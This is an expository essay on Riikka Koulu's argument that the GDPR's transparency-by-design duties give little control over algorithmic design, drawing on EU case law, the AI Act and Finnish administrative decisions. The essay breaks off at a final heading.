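# Riikka Koulu on building legal values into algorithmic design

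## Who is Riikka Koulu, and what does "by design" mean in EU law?

Riikka Koulu is a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki who studies how law and digital technology affect each other. Since February 2023, Koulu has been associate professor of the social and legal implications of AI in the faculties of Social Sciences and Law. Koulu also directs the university's Legal Tech Lab, a research hub for law, technology and society. Much of Koulu's work concerns public administration and what happens to people's legal protection when they deal with an authority through a computer system.

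Koulu came to technology from procedural law, the law governing how courts and similar bodies handle disputes. Koulu's 2016 doctoral dissertation combined procedural law with legal theory to examine how technology changes conflict management, according to the University of Helsinki. The university's *Director Riikka Koulu* page gives the subject as the "technology-enabled privatisation of coercion", which roughly means private parties using technology to enforce outcomes that once needed the state.

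Two Helsinki projects form the background to Koulu's writing on transparency. Ida Koivisto, a scholar of public law, leads AlgoT, with Koulu as deputy. The team's main hypothesis, set out in the University of Helsinki's *AlgoT*, is that making algorithms visible does not give automated decisions enough legitimacy. The team also suspects that such transparency is a kind of performance by lawyers and other experts who may be protective of their own expertise. Koulu leads the second project, DARE (Digital Administration Redesigned for Everyone). The University of Helsinki's *DARE* starts from the fact that citizens who turn to a digital authority now meet a chatbot or a web page instead of an official. People designed that interface, so it can carry their biases. The DARE team asks whether such interfaces comply with the law, and wants to establish "legal interface design" as a research field.

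Koulu's current topics are interface design and human oversight, the requirement that people be able to supervise an automated system. Koulu had already written about human oversight in two 2020 articles, *Proceduralising Control and Discretion* and *Human control over automation*. A September post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2025) cites a forthcoming work by Koulu and Koivisto on the division between humans and machines in technology regulation. Koulu was an academic visitor at Oxford in 2025, and in October of that year began managing a project that runs until September 2028 with funding from Finland's Strategic Research Council.

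The most relevant article here is Koulu's *Crafting Digital Transparency*, published in 2021 in a special issue of *Critical Analysis of Law* on digital transparency, with Koivisto as guest editor. The contributors also presented their papers at an online conference that May. The announcement, C4eJ's *Transparency in the Digital Environment* (2021), is sceptical in tone. Transparency promises that people can watch what happens "in the chambers of power" and then fix what needs fixing, and the organisers ask whether they really can. Koulu asks, more narrowly, whether a duty to build transparency into technology can bring that technology under legal control. Koulu answers that it gives no meaningful control, because the EU duty concerns data processing and finished systems, while people make the important choices earlier, in a closed design process. Koulu therefore wants openness about that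 process, and wants access to be a design goal alongside transparency.

### What Articles 12 and 25 require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, assigns duties by role. The data subject is the person the data is about. The data controller decides why and how to process the data, and bears most of the duties. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf.

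Suppose an employment office moves its application for unemployment benefit online. The applicant is the data subject and the office is the controller, even if it bought the form from a software company and pays another firm to store the answers. The storage firm is a processor. The software company may have made nearly every choice about how the form works, yet Article 25 does not apply directly to that company. The GDPR's preamble states only that producers of software "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account.

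Article 12 requires the office to give the applicant information about the processing in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". The same standard applies to messages about the applicant's rights, such as the right to see the data, and to notices of a data breach. The office must generally provide the information free of charge.

The official reading of these words is in the *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2018) from the Article 29 Working Party, which was an independent advisory body on data protection. The Working Party took "intelligible" to mean that an average member of the intended audience should understand the text, and suggested user panels and readability tests for controllers who are unsure. It took "easily accessible" to mean that people should not have to search for the information. A link to the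 privacy notice should be visible on every page of a website, and a pop-up can explain a question while someone fills in a form. Where processing is complex or unexpected, the Working Party wanted controllers to explain its most important consequences separately. On the benefits form, the office could add a short note beside the question about a partner's income to explain why it needs the figure. If software compares the answer with tax records, the applicant should also learn that a mismatch may delay payment.

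Article 25 applies at an earlier stage and has two main parts. Under data protection by design, the controller must adopt technical and organisational measures that put the GDPR's data protection principles into practice. This duty begins when the controller decides how the processing will work and lasts until the processing ends. Under data protection by default, the default settings must limit processing to the data necessary for each purpose. That limit covers how much data the controller collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The benefits form should have no question about marital history if the benefit does not depend on it, and a caseworker should not be able to browse every applicant's file.

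Article 25 is headed "data protection by design and by default" and does not contain the phrase "transparency by design". Koulu derives the phrase from the principles that Article 25 obliges controllers to build in, one of which is transparency.

Koulu attributes the guidance on Article 25 to the Working Party as well, but it was written by the body that had replaced the Working Party, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data protection authorities sit. The EDPB endorsed the Working Party's GDPR guidelines at its first plenary meeting (EDPB, *Transparency*, 2018), which may explain the confusion. The EDPB adopted a draft of its own *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) for consultation in November 2019 and the final version in October 2020. Koulu appears to quote the draft. In the article, the "means for processing"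 range "from the abstract to the concrete detailed design elements", while the final text has "from the general to the detailed design elements". Both versions then list architecture, procedures, protocols, layout and appearance, so the difference doesn't affect Koulu's argument.

The Board prescribes no particular measure. Controllers must choose measures that are effective for their own processing, after considering the available technology, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing and the risks to people. They may consider cost when choosing between effective measures, but they can't use it to justify having none. The duty also applies to systems that predate the GDPR and to buying software, so the employment office should consider data protection while it is still comparing products, and should switch off any function that lacks a legal basis. It must also be able to demonstrate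 that its measures work. The Board suggests that controllers use key performance indicators they choose themselves, such as a fall in complaints or faster replies to people who exercise their rights. Controllers may instead explain the reasoning behind their assessment.

The EDPB lists nine design elements for transparency. Information should be clear, have a definite meaning for its audience, be easy to reach, come at the right time, be relevant to the person, follow universal design, give a fair idea of what to expect, use several channels and be layered. The Board's example is a website's privacy policy with the main points on top, details in drop-down menus and video clips for the most important parts. The list is neither exhaustive nor binding, but all nine elements concern information that the controller gives the data subject about the processing. The employment office could satisfy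 all nine without telling anybody who chose the questions on the form or what alternatives the office rejected.

### Black boxes and value-sensitive design

Much of the appeal of transparency comes from the black box problem. Engineers call a component a "black box" when they can use it knowing what it does without looking inside. In debates about algorithms, the term has become a criticism. Koulu defines the problem as a combination of regulatory and technological structures that obscure how a system works. Ownership rights may keep the source code secret, and some software techniques make it impossible to work out exactly how an input led to an output.

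These obstacles need different remedies. If the employment office used a machine-learning model to select applications for fraud checks and the supplier refused to disclose the model, a court could perhaps order disclosure. But the caseworker, and even the supplier, might still be unable to tell an applicant which answers had triggered the check.

Value-sensitive design is a family of methods in which designers, before building a system, identify the human values at stake and turn them into requirements. Verhagen, Dalibert and colleagues (2016) describe in *Designing Values in an Adaptive Learning Platform* how conceptual and empirical investigations identify the values, and designers then examine whether the technology promotes or obstructs them. Koulu draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who separates instrumental values, such as efficiency and reliability, from the substantive values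 of a society, such as justice, privacy and autonomy. Legal principles belong with the substantive values. In the benefits form, a concern for fairness might lead designers to require that the system save half-finished applications, so that someone who needs a week to find a document does not have to start again.

### Hildebrandt's legal protection by design

Value-sensitive design leaves open which values designers should serve and who decides. Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer who has held posts at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and Radboud University, answers with "legal protection by design". In *Legal Protection by Design*, the values are fundamental rights and the checks and balances of the rule of law. Hildebrandt wants democratic participation and legislation to ground the design, and argues that the people a system affects must be able to contest what it does.

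This differs from using technology to force compliance, though the two are easily confused. Verhagen and colleagues cite DVD players with region codes, which stop people from playing discs bought in cheaper markets. Hildebrandt calls any such steering of behaviour by technology "techno-regulation", whether or not anyone intended it. One form is "legal by design", in which engineers translate a legal rule into code so that compliance becomes automatic or nearly so, as in a self-executing contract on a blockchain.

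Hildebrandt considers "legal by design" a contradiction in terms, because applying a legal norm requires somebody to interpret it, and somebody else can argue for a different reading. On this view, a rule that nobody can disobey is discipline or administration, not law. In the benefits example, if the statute sets a deadline but allows late applications for good cause, a clerk can listen to an applicant who has been in hospital. A form that removes the "submit" button at midnight enforces the deadline but never applies the exception, and it may leave the applicant without a decision to appeal against.

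Contestability is central because of the medium in which law developed. Hildebrandt (2017), in *Saved by Design?*, observes that modern law grew up with printed text, and that the ambiguity of natural language lets people challenge received opinion and expert evidence. Computers, however, need unambiguous instructions. Code can force people to act in a certain way, and a system that learns from data can predict a legal outcome without giving any argument for it. Designers therefore have to build in the openness to challenge that came with written law. Hildebrandt wants to safeguard both the democratic legitimacy of the infrastructure people depend on and the contestability of its "choice architecture", meaning the options a system presents and how it presents them.

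Outsiders cannot contest a system's output unless they can examine how the system performs, so Hildebrandt treats testability as a precondition of contestability and mentions open-source software as one way to provide it. Default settings could introduce procedural checks, for example to detect bias in training data. Software that predicts judgments could run several algorithms on the same data and show where their results differ, so that a lawyer could argue about the differences.

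One objection is that law should be technology-neutral, because rules written for a particular technology can hamper its development and soon go out of date. Hildebrandt accepts this aim, but takes neutrality to mean that a new technology should not deprive an existing right of its substance. Preventing that sometimes requires a rule about that specific technology. Hildebrandt also says that design is "not a panacea" and is at best a precondition for fair and accountable systems.

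Laurence Diver, a colleague of Hildebrandt's in a research project on computational law, has since extended the idea to software development. In *Digisprudence*, Diver (2022) argues that lawyers must examine the legitimacy of code at design time, before it runs, and that nobody should release code that fails this test. Diver's overarching standard is contestability, and he also calls for transparency about where code comes from and what it is for, as well as how it works.

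Hildebrandt counts Article 25 of the GDPR as an example of legal protection by design, and saw others in the draft of the EU's AI Act, such as built-in human oversight and the duty to keep logs. This classification of Article 25 is fair with respect to contestability, since the Board ties transparency to people's ability to use their rights. It is harder to defend with respect to democratic legitimacy, because under the Board's guidelines the controller chooses the measures and may also choose the indicators used to prove that they work.

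## Why does Koulu say that transparency by design gives little control?

Koulu objects to the controller's freedom to choose its own measures and indicators, but her 2021 article also looks at an earlier stage, when people design the system. Its argument has five steps.

### 1. Design is negotiation, so its products are never neutral

Koulu treats design as something people do together on a limited budget. They decide which functions come first, disagree about others and compromise. Even if nobody means to favour one group, the system reflects what they valued and whom they pictured using it.

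The theory comes from Langdon Winner, an early scholar of science and technology studies, who asked in a 1980 article whether artefacts have politics. According to Koulu, Winner found that they can in two ways. Some artefacts are political because of how people design or deploy them, and a different design would have had different effects. Others are political however they are designed. For example, a state that keeps atom bombs needs a strict, centralised chain of command, and redesigning the bomb would not change that.

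Koulu thinks software for legal decisions could fit either description. It may inherit the centralised authority of the courts and agencies that use it, although legal safeguards against the abuse of power count against that view. The case for opening up design depends on the software being the flexible kind, since there would be little point in examining design choices that made no difference.

Winner's best-known example of flexible design is a set of low road bridges in New York. In the story, the city's powerful planner, Robert Moses, had them built too low for buses, which kept poor people and minorities out of certain areas. Koulu acknowledges criticism of the story, citing a 1999 article by Bernward Joerges, and says that people have changed it to suit their arguments. Koulu still uses it to illustrate how a structure can physically shut people out.

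The argument holds even if the story about Moses is wrong, because Koulu says designers can build in values without intending to. Koulu also gives a Finnish example that does not depend on designers being prejudiced. An employment authority had optimised and tested a web service for benefit claimants only on laptops, although jobseekers mostly used phones, where important content was inaccessible. Phone users failed to fill in required content, and the authority then demanded money back from them. In an official decision, Finland's Chancellor of Justice, who reviews the legality of what authorities do, criticised the authority for not considering how people would access the service.

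### 2. Code steers people without a legislature

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that software code regulates behaviour online alongside law, markets and social norms. Ronald Leenes, whom Koulu quotes, adds that such controls are powerful because they work in advance. For example, a benefits form that removes its "submit" button at midnight makes it impossible to apply late. Hildebrandt calls this kind of control "techno-regulation".

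Koulu concludes that if code works as law, writing it is a kind of legislative drafting, but without the political constraints on a legislature. Koulu calls this lack of democratic control the legitimacy gap.

The comparison is loose in places. Critics have called Lessig's position "cyber-paternalism" because it treats code as a hidden form of control and holds that legislation must protect people from it. Hildebrandt also points out that a technology's effects depend on where and how people use it, though Koulu replies that law also works case by case. Parliaments also leave much of the detail to officials, and are not expected to vote on matters such as the order of options in a drop-down menu.

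The gap matters most where a small choice decides who receives a benefit and nobody outside the project could have objected in time. Winner explains that design is most flexible when an organisation is deciding whether and how to introduce a technology. After that, the money already spent and people's habits make the early choices hard to change, as happens with old legislation. An applicant who learns how the system works only once it is running can no longer influence most of it.

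### 3. The GDPR's transparency duties concern data processing

Articles 12 and 25 lead controllers to give people clear information about what happens to their data. Koulu argues that the rules actually target the algorithmic system, since the guidance on Article 25 discusses its architecture and default settings. Under either reading, the duties apply to a product or its operation, so they don't reveal the discussions in which people decided how to design it.

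Suppose the employment office's fraud-check model gives extra weight to a recent change of address. From a good privacy notice, applicants would learn that the office uses their address history to select cases for checking. They would not learn that two members of the project team had objected, or that the office kept the feature because removing it from the supplier's package would have cost too much. Those facts belong to what Koulu calls transparency *of* design, which is "not at the core" of transparency *by* design in data protection law.

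"Transparency by design" can have a broader meaning than it does in the GDPR. Koulu cites work on open government by Marijn Janssen and colleagues, who use the phrase for design processes as well as their outcomes. Koulu thinks the GDPR's version depoliticises design because it turns a dispute about priorities into a question of how clearly the data controller writes.

### 4. Transparency becomes both the means and the end

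Koulu finds the GDPR's logic circular because its objective is transparency and controllers meet it by providing transparent information. A controller can therefore prove success by pointing to the information it has provided, perhaps with some performance indicators.

Koulu draws on Ida Koivisto, who argues that transparency of this sort becomes a performance in which the organisation displays its openness but the audience never sees what lies behind the display. In *Can transparency make automated decision-making understandable?*, an interview with the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), Koivisto says that those who provide transparency also shape it, and that concern for their reputation may influence how much they show. Even full disclosure is limited by what people can understand, a problem Koivisto also sees in debates about open-source software.

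Koulu had taken a milder view of transparency three years before the 2021 article. In *Limits, Opportunities and Ethics of AI in the Courts*, slides for a Council of Europe event on AI in the judiciary, Koulu (2018) called transparency "no silver bullet but it's a start". Koulu warned that transparency guarantees neither understanding nor fairness, rejected a ban on black boxes as unrealistic, and suggested that algorithmic tools could make human reasoning more transparent. The 2021 article ends in nearly the same words, but there Koulu calls transparency of design "a start". Koulu therefore still saw value in transparency, but wanted it applied to design.

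The charge of circularity goes a little too far. Koulu notes that, under the Working Party's guidelines, people must understand what a controller does before they can contest it. Information that helps somebody overturn a bad decision has a purpose beyond transparency, though Koulu's article has no data on how often people manage to use it that way.

### 5. Opening the box does not reveal the choices

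Even if the controller opened the black box completely, that would not show how a decision came about. Koulu remarks that inside a computer one finds wires and circuits, just as one finds veins and brain tissue inside a human decision-maker. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as publishing the source code or explaining which changes to the input would have altered the output. Koulu objects that these change what is being explained without making it any more accessible.

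Koulu takes a further difficulty from a 1993 article by Winner on opening the black box and finding it empty. Code contains only what the designers built, so reading it does not reveal the options they rejected, the questions nobody raised or the users nobody thought of. These omissions also shape what a technology does to people. In the Finnish case, an expert reading the source code might have noticed that the pages suited a large screen, but would not have learned from the code alone why the authority had tested only on laptops.

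This may set a higher standard for machines than for people, a risk Koulu mentions. Officials and judges don't disclose all their thoughts either. This objection is weaker against openness about design, which would require people to give reasons for their decisions, as public officials often have to do already.

### Does the GDPR reach the design process or not?

Early in the article, Koulu writes that the EU's data protection framework "seems to enable" a focus on design processes. About ten pages later, Koulu writes that the GDPR's transparency requirements "do not seem to extend" to those processes, which looks like a contradiction.

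The earlier statement is well supported, because the EDPB counts architecture and layout among the means of processing. Article 25 therefore governs design to the extent that design affects data protection. Koulu also points to the data protection impact assessment, in which a controller examines the risks of its processing. Article 35 of the GDPR requires controllers to seek the views of data subjects "where appropriate" during this assessment.

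The later statement concerns disclosure. A controller must make its design decisions properly and be able to demonstrate compliance to a supervisory authority, but it has no general duty to tell applicants or the public how it reached those decisions. On this reading, the two statements are consistent, because the GDPR regulates part of the design process without opening it to outsiders. Koulu doesn't say this explicitly, and at one point claims that the GDPR and its guidelines fail to account for the "value-sensitive and inherently political nature of design". That claim is too broad, because the rules list layout among the things a controller must get right. It is fair about who takes part in design, because the controller decides when consultation is appropriate.

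Koulu could have put more emphasis on the fact that Article 25 binds controllers, not software makers. An employment office that buys a finished product determines the layout of its forms mainly by choosing that product, and it is the supplier who knows the reasons for the layout. The office could require an explanation in the contract. Otherwise, even a very open office will have little to disclose, because it never learned why the form looks as it does.

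### A right to an explanation of automated decisions

Courts and legislators have developed the law since 2021. The most important ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated system to assess CK's finances and found them inadequate.

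CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to provide meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company claimed trade secrecy and lost in an Austrian court in October 2019. It had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and it added nothing after losing. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the order, decided that this was enough. CK then went to another court, which noticed that the information the company had given CK, including a score, indicated very good credit, while the actual profiling had classed CK as unable to afford €10 a month.

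The Court of Justice answered that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Providing an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country's law may not exclude access as a rule whenever trade secrets are at stake, as Austria's did.

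This answers part of Koulu's fourth step. Dun & Bradstreet's description of equal weighting is close to what Koivisto means by a performance, and the words "actually applied" address that kind of gap between what is shown and what is done. If the two results differed, the company has to explain the difference. In the FCAI interview, however, Koivisto observes that explanations in general reverse the promise of transparency, because people must again trust what somebody tells them instead of seeing for themselves. The Court's procedure for trade secrets reduces that problem a little, since an authority or judge sees the disputed material.

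CK can find out which personal data counted and how they led to the score, but the design process remains closed. The ruling does not oblige the company to explain why it chose those factors, what it tried first or whether anyone warned against them. It also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it would have done little for Finnish jobseekers struggling with a web page on their phones. The control it offers is also slow, as more than five years passed between the final Austrian order and the Court's explanation of what such an order requires.

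### The AI Act's documentation duties

The EU's AI Act comes much closer to what Koulu asked for. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to prepare technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into service. By placing this duty on the software maker, the Act fills the gap left by Article 25 of the GDPR.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents of the documentation. The provider must describe how it developed the system, including any ready-made tools from other companies. It must record the key design choices, the reasons for them and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used. It must also state what the system is designed to optimise for, and attach test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For the fraud-check model,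 the supplier would have to write down why a change of address counts and what it assumed about people who move often.

The AI Act still doesn't require some of what Koulu means by transparency of design. The provider must document trade-offs only in the technical solutions it adopted to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it need not mention a feature that the team dropped to save money. Annex IV also has no heading for who took part in the design or whom the provider consulted. Smaller companies may use a simplified form under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, so how many design reasons are documented will depend largely on how much room that form leaves for them. The Act also covers only AI systems, so it may not apply to a badly arranged web form.

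The larger limitation is that providers write the documentation for national authorities and for notified bodies, the organisations that check whether certain products comply with EU law. Under Article 74 of the Act, market surveillance authorities have full access to the documentation and to the data sets used in development. They can also obtain source code, but only on a reasoned request and under strict conditions. For some systems, including those built into very large online platforms, the Commission's AI Office takes the place of the national authority.

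Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality ombudsman, may also see the documentation if they need it for their work. Since the July amendment, these requests have gone through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documentation from the provider if necessary. None of these provisions gives access to the applicant, a journalist or a claimants' association. A regulator may therefore learn why the model treats a change of address as suspicious without the person it flagged finding out. This gives officials real control over designers but does little to close the democratic part of the legitimacy gap. The authorities also see the documentation after the provider has made its choices, so outsiders have no say while the design is still flexible.

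The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the time of the update, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

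A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If an employment office starts using a high-risk system before December 2027 and doesn't change its design significantly, the supplier may not have to explain its choices to a regulator under the Act until the summer of 2030.

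## What does Koulu want added to transparency?

The AI Act lets officials see some of a designer's reasons, but only after the designer has made the choices. Koulu wants people outside the project to see design decisions too, and to take part while those decisions are still open. In the 2021 article, Koulu compares transparency to a window into a building and asks how people can get inside.

Under transparency of design, an organisation would disclose how it arrived at a system's design, including the disagreements and compromises. Koulu expects this to make the politics of design visible, because outsiders could see that somebody had ranked one value above another and could ask who took part in the decision. Disclosure would not guarantee that designers rank the values well.

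Koulu adds access to justice, an idea from procedural law that refers to people's practical ability to use the law and its institutions. Scholars of the subject study the thresholds that keep people who need legal protection from seeking it, and Koulu treats a bad interface as a new threshold of this kind. Koulu uses "access" in two senses. One is entry to the design process, as when benefit claimants help decide what an employment office's online form should ask. The other is a quality of the finished system, such as whether a claimant with a cheap phone can complete the form.

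An office can involve users in designing a form without making it easy to use, and vice versa. A claimants' association could sit on the project team for a form that still fails on phones, and good engineers could build an easy form without consulting anybody.

Koulu also asks whether putting transparency first leaves more of the work to the people who need access. An office that publishes a clear explanation of a confusing form is being transparent, but the claimant still has to complete the form. Koulu thinks the law should provide access as well as information.

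Koulu doesn't say which outsiders would have a right to take part in the design process, at what stage, or what would happen if claimants and the office disagreed. One existing route is public procurement, where buyers of information systems can consider end-users' perspective. The employment office could talk to claimants before it writes the tender, while it can still ask suppliers for something different. But several areas of law regulate design, including data protection, liability, competition and procurement, and Koulu partly blames this fragmentation for the lack of attention to the design process itself.

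### Why Koulu thinks access is easier to test

Koulu proposes using usability to check whether a finished product serves a value such as access. Researchers in human-computer interaction already study usability, and can count how many people finish a task and see where the others give up. Koulu wants usability indicators that draw on law and social research, and would make measurable usability a precondition for digitalising legal decisions.

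The model is the EU's Web Accessibility Directive (2016/2102), which has applied to public sector websites since September 2020. It requires public bodies to follow technical standards and procedural safeguards so that people with disabilities can use their sites. A committee of the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, summarised the basic requirements: people must be able to perceive and understand the content, and the interface and navigation must be operable and reliable. The Finnish bill, the Eduskunta's *HE 60/2018 vp* (2018), also provided for accessibility statements, a supervisory authority and ways for users to enforce their rights. Koulu values such rules because they turn a broad aim into indicators a team can use in testing.

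Koulu also sees an opportunity in the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, but that assessment concerns risks from the use of personal data. A form that handles data lawfully but breaks on phones could pass it. In *Algoritmi päätöksentekijänä*, a report for the Finnish government, Koulu, Mäihäniemi and colleagues (2019) had recommended a broader assessment. It would cover the effects of algorithmic systems both before and after an authority puts them into use, partly to avoid unforeseen side effects.

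The contrast with transparency is weaker than Koulu suggests, because controllers can test transparency too. The Article 29 Working Party had already recommended readability tests and user panels for privacy notices. But a readability test shows only whether applicants understand a notice about their data, so controllers still need a usability test to find out whether applicants can submit the application.

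### The Finnish jobseekers' service

Koulu's main example is decision OKV/2019/1/2017 from Finland's Chancellor of Justice, which concerned the website of the public employment offices. Oikeuskanslerinvirasto's *Valtioneuvoston oikeuskanslerin kertomus vuodelta 2018* (2019), the annual report of the Chancellor's office, contains the official summary. Three people complained that the site had become confusing and hard to use after a redesign in July 2017. Its guidance was so poor that their registration as unemployed ended without their noticing, and their unemployment benefit stopped.

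Kimmo Hakonen, standing in for the Deputy Chancellor, decided the three complaints together. Hakonen reasoned that the employment ministry and its offices had a greater responsibility to make the service coherent and easy to understand because people's ability to use web services varies greatly and failure here had a severe consequence, the loss of the benefit. Because the ministry had since made several changes in response to users' feedback, Hakonen only drew its attention to its duty to arrange services so that people can easily see what they have to do.

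Oikeuskanslerinvirasto describes the same decision more harshly elsewhere in the annual report. It says the service, even after changes, was not coherent enough to give every user a real chance of managing their affairs. The office also says that usability problems affect people with good digital skills. When inspecting two regional centres, the Deputy Chancellor heard that the system worked badly and that the language made electronic services hard for some immigrants.

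The official summary mentions neither the laptop-only testing nor the recovery of money from phone users, so these details rest on Koulu's account. Koulu calls the decision "condemnatory", a strong word for a reminder to a ministry. But in both accounts, the authority is responsible for a service that its users could not get through, and that responsibility does not depend on what the authority told them about their data.

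The decision also supports Koulu's argument in a way the article doesn't mention. In the annual report, Chancellor Tuomas Pöysti cites it in connection with a rule about official language, under which a document should be consistent and easy to understand as a whole, and he says the same applies to public web services. Finnish law could therefore already treat usability as a legal duty, without a new theory of access. However, Hakonen applied that duty only after people had lost their benefits, whereas Koulu wants designers to consider access from the start.

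### What a laptop-only test would report

A test can be very misleading. Suppose 1,000 people try to complete a benefits form, 30% on laptops and 70% on phones. 95% of the laptop users succeed, but only 40% of the phone users do.

| Device | Users | Success rate | Complete the form | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 300 | 95% | 285 | 15 |
| Phone | 700 | 40% | 280 | 420 |
| All | 1,000 | 56.5% | 565 | 435 |

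A team that tested only on laptops would report a success rate of 95%, which is correct for laptops. The rate across all users is 56.5%, and phone users account for 420 of the 435 failures. If another 100 people give up at the login page and the office counts only those who open the form, its figure stays at 56.5%, although only 51.4% of the people who needed the form completed it.

Completion can be the wrong thing to measure. Koulu cites research by Ayelet Sela, who studies online courts, on "digital choice architecture", the way a digital interface presents people's options. People often decide faster and with less thought on a screen, especially a phone, than offline. The position of an icon or the order of a drop-down menu can influence what they choose. So a claimant may complete the form but pick the wrong option because it came first. In the Finnish case, people didn't notice that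 their registration had broken off, so a survey right afterwards might have recorded them as satisfied.

Koulu concedes that critics may see indicators of access to justice as an attempt to measure the unmeasurable, but replies first that even insufficient indicators are better than none. The invented example counts against this, because a manager who sees 95% has less reason to look for a problem than a manager with no figure. The second, better reply is that choosing an indicator forces a team to state whom it has in mind, and others can then dispute the choice. This works only if the team publishes how it tested the form and on whom, so the indicators depend on transparency of design.

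### Who counts as a user?

Koulu argues that designers always have some user in mind and that their choices favour people who resemble that user. The Chancellor's office dealt with an example in Omakanta, the Finnish service where people see their prescriptions and health records. Parents could see the records of children under ten. From that age only the child had access, even if the child wanted a parent to see the records. Logging in required online banking codes, a mobile certificate or an electronic identity card, so if a child had none of these, neither the child nor the parents could see the records.

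According to Oikeuskanslerinvirasto, the age limit existed because the software's developers had not built a way to record a child's maturity or whether the child had agreed to share the information. The Deputy Chancellor found that the limit endangered families' rights to equality and social security. A usability test with adult patients would have missed the problem because it affected people who could not log in.

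Koulu has since examined the citizen's place in legislation as well as in software. In *Imaginaries of better administration*, Esko and Koulu (2023) studied how Finland prepared legislation to permit automated decisions in public administration. They analysed this "law in the making" using ideas from science and technology studies, public administration research and socio-legal studies, and looked for "imaginaries", or visions of what digital administration should become. They found four: an understandable, a self-monitoring, an adaptive and a responsible administration.

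All four labels describe the authority. Esko and Koulu argue that the process reflected the authorities' point of view and served their need to legitimise automation they already used. It treated technology as unproblematic and lacked the citizens' perspective. The administration says it wants engaged citizens, but Esko and Koulu ask whether influence now runs only from the authorities to the public.

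The study interprets one legislative process in one country, and the visions of administration it examines are not evidence of how citizens fare under the finished law. It still complicates Koulu's earlier argument about the legitimacy gap, which used legislation as the democratic standard that software design fails to meet. If lawmakers can also overlook citizens, copying the procedures of lawmaking will not be enough to make design democratic.

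### The "user" in the AI Act

The same problem appears in the vocabulary of the AI Act. The European Commission's original proposal defined a "user" as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, whereas in ordinary speech the user is the person in front of the screen. The final text calls this party the "deployer". If an employment office runs a model that selects benefit applications for fraud checks, the office is the deployer. The caseworker who reads the results acts for the office, and the claimant is neither user nor deployer.

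Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson (2024), in *User accounts*, compare these legal terms with theories of the user in human-computer interaction research and find a mismatch. When lawmakers take a concept from another field, they cut it off from the discussions that gave it meaning, which may make its future interpretation unpredictable. This is a particular difficulty for public law, whose vocabulary reflects the unequal relationship between the state and the citizen. The AI Act's terms have little connection with that vocabulary because the Act regulates public and private bodies alike. The Act introduces the deployer as a new party, but its concepts mostly leave citizens out. Koivisto and colleagues say this may blur who holds power over whom.

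The change from "user" to "deployer" at least removes an ambiguity, since a claimant is clearly not a deployer. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer for an explanation, but this gives them a role only after the decision. A supplier that asks what its "users" need may still consult the office without consulting any claimants.

EU law gives other people a role in automated systems. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto examine these roles in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The AI Act requires someone to oversee high-risk systems and be able to stop them. The GDPR lets people ask for human intervention in some automated decisions, and the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to have qualified staff to handle complaints about content moderation. The people in these roles normally act for the organisation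 using the system, so having a human in the loop does not give citizens a role.

Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that human overseers always provide much protection. Overseers can become "mere rubber stampers" when a system is too complex for them to judge, and the AI Act presumes they have almost superhuman abilities. Schwemer and Koivisto want researchers to assess the quality, timing and expertise of human input before anyone assumes it works. Citizens' input into design deserves the same scrutiny. A claimant who sees a finished prototype a week before launch has taken part, but probably too late to change much.

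### Participation without influence

Koulu recognises that participation can become a rubber stamp, and connects this danger with proceduralisation, the habit of answering a problem by setting up a process. The process can make a decision look legitimate even though the participants had no real influence. For example, an authority may invite stakeholders to meetings without intending to use what they say.

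Koulu also admits a second weakness of proceduralisation, which is that the concept may explain very little because almost anything can count as a process, including a trial, the passage of a law, data processing and writing software. Koulu sees some advantage in this breadth, because a vocabulary that lawyers and software engineers share makes it easier to translate between them.

In reply to the rubber-stamp objection, Koulu says that anyone who studies design processes must look at the people in them as well as the procedures. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it gives claimants no power over an authority that ignores them. Koulu also points out that groups tend to solve creative problems better when they pool their knowledge. That gives an authority a reason to consult if it wants a better system, but little reason if it mainly wants a cheaper one or has already signed the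 contract.

The two halves of Koulu's proposal could support each other here. If the employment office had to publish what claimants asked for and why it refused, outsiders could more easily spot a consultation that had changed nothing. But the office would still be reporting on itself, which invites the kind of performance Koivisto describes. Usability figures from a wide range of claimants would be harder to fake. If most people on phones still cannot finish the form, the consultation has achieved little, even if the minutes suggest otherwise.

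### When a well-designed system fails

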